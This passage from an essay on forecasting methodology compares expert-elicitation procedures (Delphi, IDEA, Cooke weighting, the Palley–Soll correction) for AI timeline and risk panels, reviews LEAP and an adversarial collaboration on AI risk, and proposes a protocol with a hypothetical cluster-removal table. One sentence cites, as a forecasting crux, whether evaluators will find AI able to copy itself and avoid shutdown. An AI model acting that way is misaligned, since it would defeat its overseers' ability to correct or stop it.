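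Panels can recover part of that knowledge by hearing from people who don't vote. Laboratories could present evidence to a panel on AI timelines, as drug companies do to FDA committees. Insiders' public statements can also be enough, as when one superforecaster took Demis Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems seriously. A witness contributes less than a member, though, because she isn't there to correct misunderstandings when the panel discusses her evidence.

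Hearing insiders as witnesses also works only if the panel can check what they say against another source. Before an FDA committee met in 2020 to discuss aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, FDA staff and the manufacturer, Biogen, wrote a joint briefing document. Congressional investigators later found that the two had worked closely for months and that the FDA had given Biogen the draft text of the FDA's own review. The FDA told the investigators that it generally wants separate documents, but it had drafted joint ones nine times by then, and Lurie counted three more afterwards. Even committee members with no ties to Biogen could still have started from an account that Biogen had helped to write.

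## Elicitation protocols for AI timelines and risk scenarios

After choosing a panel, an organiser must decide how to question its members and combine their answers into one forecast. Four procedures have some record of success: the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol, Roger Cooke's weighting by test questions, and a correction for shared information devised by Asa Palley and Jack Soll. That record comes mostly from engineering, ecology and laboratory quizzes, so applying it to AI timelines is an extrapolation. The procedures were not designed with social ties in mind, but each blocks some of the ways such ties can shift a forecast.

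### Private answers before and after discussion

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and asks them to answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator reports the median or average of the final answers.

In an early trial of the Delphi method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the true number, so the trial showed only that Delphi can produce agreement. The Zurich students' estimates of murders and population density also converged without clearly becoming more accurate as a group.

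Later studies used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering almanac questions, which are very different from questions about AI timelines.

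Anonymity helps when a social tie biases forecasts because other people will see the answer. A junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and an expert who hopes for a laboratory job can give a high risk estimate without the laboratory finding out. But Delphi may worsen the bias from panel selection. If thirty of forty panelists belong to one community, the other ten see in the summary that they are outliers and are then asked to reconsider.

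Hemming lists the steps of the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The organiser recruits a diverse group, and each member investigates the problem alone and submits a private, anonymous estimate. Everyone then sees the estimates and discusses them with a facilitator. Finally, each person submits a second anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* describes the procedure as a modified Delphi. Members don't have to reach agreement.

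In the IDEA protocol, an expert estimating a quantity such as a date gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value, in that order. The best guess comes after the two extremes so that the expert doesn't fix on it and then draw a narrow range around it.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants with varying expertise into eight groups and scored the answers once the events had happened. The groups' pooled judgments almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence for pooling and for a second estimate after discussion, but it doesn't show how much the private first estimate contributed.

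I would still keep the private first estimate, because it records what each panelist thought before the discussion. FDA committee members now vote simultaneously, but only after hours of discussion, so there is no such record of their initial views. An organiser using IDEA can see who changed their estimate and whose estimate they moved towards. If the organiser also knew who was friends with whom, they could check whether panelists move towards their friends more than towards strangers with equally good arguments.

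Neither procedure changes assumptions that an expert has absorbed over years. The professor who forecasts 2031 would give the same year if she answered alone, because she has adopted her former students' view of AI.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Cooke's method assesses how well experts judge, regardless of who they know. Alongside the real question, the organiser asks about a dozen test questions from the same field, whose answers only the organiser has access to. For each one, the expert gives a low value that they think the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

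The method scores experts on calibration and information. Calibration measures how plausible an expert's hits and misses would be if the chances they stated were right. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, because a very wide range, such as 2027 to 3000, can be correct without being useful. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by information, and an expert whose calibration falls below a threshold gets no weight.

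Calibration has the most effect on an expert's influence because calibration scores can fall very fast. Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions with ranges that should each have a 90 percent chance of containing the truth. One expert's ranges contain 18 of the answers, the expected number. The other's contain only 10, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 attempts. The overconfident expert would lose almost all influence, however eminent.

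Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this weighting with equal weighting in 33 professional studies. It did better in 32 when they judged it on the same test questions that had set the weights, which is not a fair test. When they judged it on questions held back from the weighting, it did better in 26. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated than equally weighted ones.

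For AI timelines, the test questions could cover benchmark scores, company revenue and the use of AI at work over the next year. An expert who expects everything to happen too soon would get less weight, whether the habit came from friends, temperament or a financial stake. This is useful because the organiser wouldn't have to decide which friendships count. But Cooke's method scores each expert separately, so ten people who rely on the same well-informed source could all earn high weights and then make the same mistake on the real question.

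### Subtracting what everyone has read

Palley and Soll's method deals with that kind of repetition and adds only one question. Besides giving their own forecast, experts predict the average of the other panelists' forecasts.

Suppose everyone on a large panel has read the same report, which points to 2030. Each expert also has private evidence, which differs from person to person but averages 2042. If experts give the report and their own evidence equal weight, their forecasts average 2036. This simple average in effect counts the report once for every reader. The best estimate is about 2042, because the report is only one observation and the private evidence comes from many independent ones.

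Now each expert guesses what the others will say. She knows that they have read the report, and her best guess about their private evidence is her own forecast. Her prediction is therefore halfway between 2030 and her forecast, and across the panel these predictions average 2033. They are closer to the report than the forecasts are, and the difference shows which way the shared information has pulled:

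corrected forecast = average forecast + (average forecast − average prediction of others)

Here that gives 2036 + 3 = 2039. Dividing the three-year difference by the weight experts put on private evidence, one half, would give the full correction to 2042. An organiser rarely knows that weight, so Palley and Soll recommend the smaller correction. In three experiments, one with controlled information and two with real-world questions, they found that it could significantly outperform the simple average.

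The method works only if experts know what they share. Someone who picked up an assumption from friends ten years ago may think it is her own conclusion and expect others to disagree. The correction could then move the forecast the wrong way. People also tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, which would shrink the correction. And if everyone's private evidence has the same bias, subtracting the report doesn't help. For AI timelines, the method is worth trying only as a low-effort addition.

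### A question that confused two forecasts

Palley and Soll's method keeps an expert's own forecast separate from her prediction about other people. LEAP combined the two in a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, asking panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers objected that it had presented the answers as probabilities.

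An expert's answer would depend on how she read the question. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. If she misreads the question as asking for her own probability, she will answer 20. If she wants to minimise her squared error, the measure the institute uses to score the question, she should answer 26 (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). If she reports the share she considers most likely, she will answer 10.

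The correction fixed the description but not the data, because nobody knows how many people answered a different question from the one written. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had.

The institute had a reasonable motive for the odd wording. It wants to score its panelists, and in 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress was "rapid", whereas anyone can count votes. One of the researchers also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. But I think it would be better to do as the critics suggested and ask for the expert's own probability first, then separately for the prediction about the panel.

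Critics also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected much less progress had no lower scenario to choose, and might treat the slow one as the minimum. A member of the LEAP team replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. If one reader finds a description wildly ambitious and another finds it out of date, their percentages aren't comparable. People in different communities may also interpret the same words differently, which would look like a difference in forecasts.

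Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios in their survey on the economy, but asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. They checked that each person's three probabilities added up to 100 percent and that forecasts for the separate scenarios were consistent with the overall forecast. When they weren't, the researchers invited the participant to revise them.

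The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than any influence of social ties found in this literature. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can shift timelines by 10 to 15 years, about the gap between the professor who said 2031 and the colleague who said 2042. Changing the definition has an even larger effect. In one AI Impacts survey, the median forecast was 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

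For small probabilities, the answer format alone can affect estimates more than any other factor. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Experts' answers probably vary less with the format, but an organiser who used a different format for each of two communities could not interpret the difference between their estimates.

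### Eight weeks of structured argument

If experts disagree because they move in different circles, bringing them together might reduce the disagreement. The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. It asked them for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

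In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and searched for cruxes, which are events, usually checkable by 2030, that would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median risk at the start | Median risk at the end |
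|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's estimates was not all due to argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six of the group's members lowered their estimates, and that three of the six credited the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

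Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the failure, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although a reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's opening point, that survival requires many things to go right. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

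The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed what proponents and critics of AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast, also found that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions rather than morals.

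The most interesting result for the study of social ties is that, for both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence. They acknowledge that people might instead be deferring to their social or intellectual circle, and they couldn't separate the two explanations. If everyone in a circle waits for the others to change their minds first, the circle could keep a mistaken view for a long time even though each member is being sensible.

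This was a hard test of structured argument because the institute deliberately chose people who strongly disagreed. It had no comparison group that read for eight weeks without meeting the other side. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had referred the concerned experts, so the influence of those experts' beliefs can't be separated from that of their network positions. The study is fairly good evidence that two months of argument won't close a gap of this size, but it doesn't show whether friendships sustained the disagreement.

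Cooke's test questions are less useful for long-range risk, and evidence from cruxes helps to explain why. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, leaving nearly 95 percent of their disagreement.

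Test questions can only separate people who answer them differently. Suppose concerned experts give an event a 70 percent chance by 2030 and sceptics give it 60 percent. If the event happens, the result favours the concerned experts' forecast by only 1.17 to 1. If ten such events all happened, the results would favour their forecasts by less than five to one, even if the events were independent, which AI milestones aren't. By comparison, the two groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 160.

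Weighting by short-run accuracy could also backfire. If an expert does well on benchmark questions because friends tell her about the next model, Cooke's method would give extra weight to her estimate of catastrophic risk, even though the same friendships may bias that estimate downward.

### A protocol for two questions

The protocol below combines the more promising parts of these methods. Its timeline question is when AGI, as defined by LEAP, will be on sale. Its risk scenario is that AI directly causes more than a million deaths in a single year before 2040.

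| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Define the event and who will judge it | Tested: wording strongly affects answers |
| Sample from several communities | Partly tested: LEAP samples by occupation |
| Record social ties and main sources | Proposal |
| Collect private estimates and reasons, then discuss and repeat | Tested outside AI |
| Ask for a prediction of the panel's average | Tested outside AI |
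| Ask what would change the estimate | Tested on AI risk, with little convergence |
| Publish the results by group | Partly tested: by occupation, not by tie |
| Remove each cluster in turn | Proposal for social ties |

The organiser should ask for the probability that AGI arrives by 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2100, and include a "later or never" option. For a randomly chosen half of the panel, the organiser could instead give probabilities and ask for the corresponding years. Comparing the two halves would show how much the question format affects the forecasts. Judges with no ties to AI companies should decide whether AGI has arrived, in line with Sarma and colleagues' view that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

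For the risk scenario, it helps to ask separately how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. An expert might give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2035, and put the risk of a million deaths at 5 percent if it arrives by then and 1 percent if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is then 2.6 percent (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1). A friend at a laboratory might talk her into earlier dates, which would raise the 40 percent, while affection for the friend might make her lenient about the risk, which would lower the 5 percent. These changes push the overall estimate in opposite directions, so a single number could hide both. The organiser should also collect each estimate as a percentage and as "1 in X", and go back to anyone whose two answers don't match.

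Some experts will say they have no idea, and a single probability hides this. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. Asking experts for both a lower and an upper bound would distinguish someone who has good reason to say 3 percent from someone who picked it from a range of 0 to 50. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large panel of AI experts.

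Each expert would list her ties confidentially and name the two or three people or reports that most influenced her forecast, as *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends doing in conversation. These lists will be incomplete, because people forget where they got an idea.

Asking experts what would change their estimates also checks whether those estimates are consistent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 percent and finds a crux with a 20 percent chance of happening. The participant would put the risk at 6.2 percent if it happened and 29.7 percent if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average 25 percent, which matches the original estimate. The answers also provide a record of how each expert said she would update. If the event happens and an expert doesn't change her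 estimate, the organiser can ask why, and compare her with panelists who said they would make the same change but have different friends.

All this takes time. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, observe that most people who design an elicitation must balance best practice against practical constraints. An organiser who has to cut something should probably cut the discussion before cutting the private estimates or the record of sources.

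### Removing one cluster at a time

In a hypothetical example, forty experts complete the protocol, ten from each of four clusters. The organiser groups them by their recorded ties, so an academic with close friends at several laboratories is placed with the company staff.

| Cluster | AGI by 2035 | Panel average without this cluster | A million deaths by 2040 | Panel average without this cluster |
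|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to AI companies | 55% | 45.7% | 2% | 8.7% |
| Close to AI safety groups | 65% | 42.3% | 20% | 2.7% |
| Academics close to neither | 40% | 50.7% | 4% | 8.0% |
| Superforecasters | 32% | 53.3% | 2% | 8.7% |
| Whole panel | 48% | | 7% | |

The timeline estimate is fairly robust, since the chance of AGI by 2035 stays between 42 and 53 percent whichever cluster the organiser removes. The risk estimate falls from 7 percent to 2.7 percent without the ten people in the safety cluster, so an official who quotes 7 percent is relying mostly on their views. Those ten may understand the danger best, but the calculation can't show whether they are right.

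Reporting the median would make the problem less visible without solving it. With three clusters near 2 to 4 percent, the panel's median would probably be about 3 percent and would hardly move when the safety cluster left. The official would also learn almost nothing from it about the quarter of the panel whose estimates are several times higher.

The organiser needs to know how much the average would move by chance. If individual timeline answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, removing ten people at random would typically shift the average by about 2.3 points. Removing the company cluster shifts it by the same amount, so this panel would provide no good evidence that company ties affect the average. Removing the safety cluster shifts it by 5.7 points, which would be unusual for ten people chosen at random.

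Grouping experts by their sources may reveal more than grouping them by their friends. Suppose 16 of the 40 experts, spread across all four clusters, name the same report as their main source. They give AGI by 2035 an average probability of 66 percent, while the other 24 give it 36 percent. Removing the 16 would lower the overall forecast from 48 to 36 percent, twice the effect of removing any one cluster. Counting them as a single expert would lower it to 37 percent.

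That would be too harsh if the 16 had checked the report carefully and found it convincing, since their agreement would then be evidence for it. Their written reasons should help the organiser tell whether they did. A small shift wouldn't prove that the panel is independent either. If all forty experts had learned about AI from the same few people, they would share the same error, and removing any cluster would barely change the answer.
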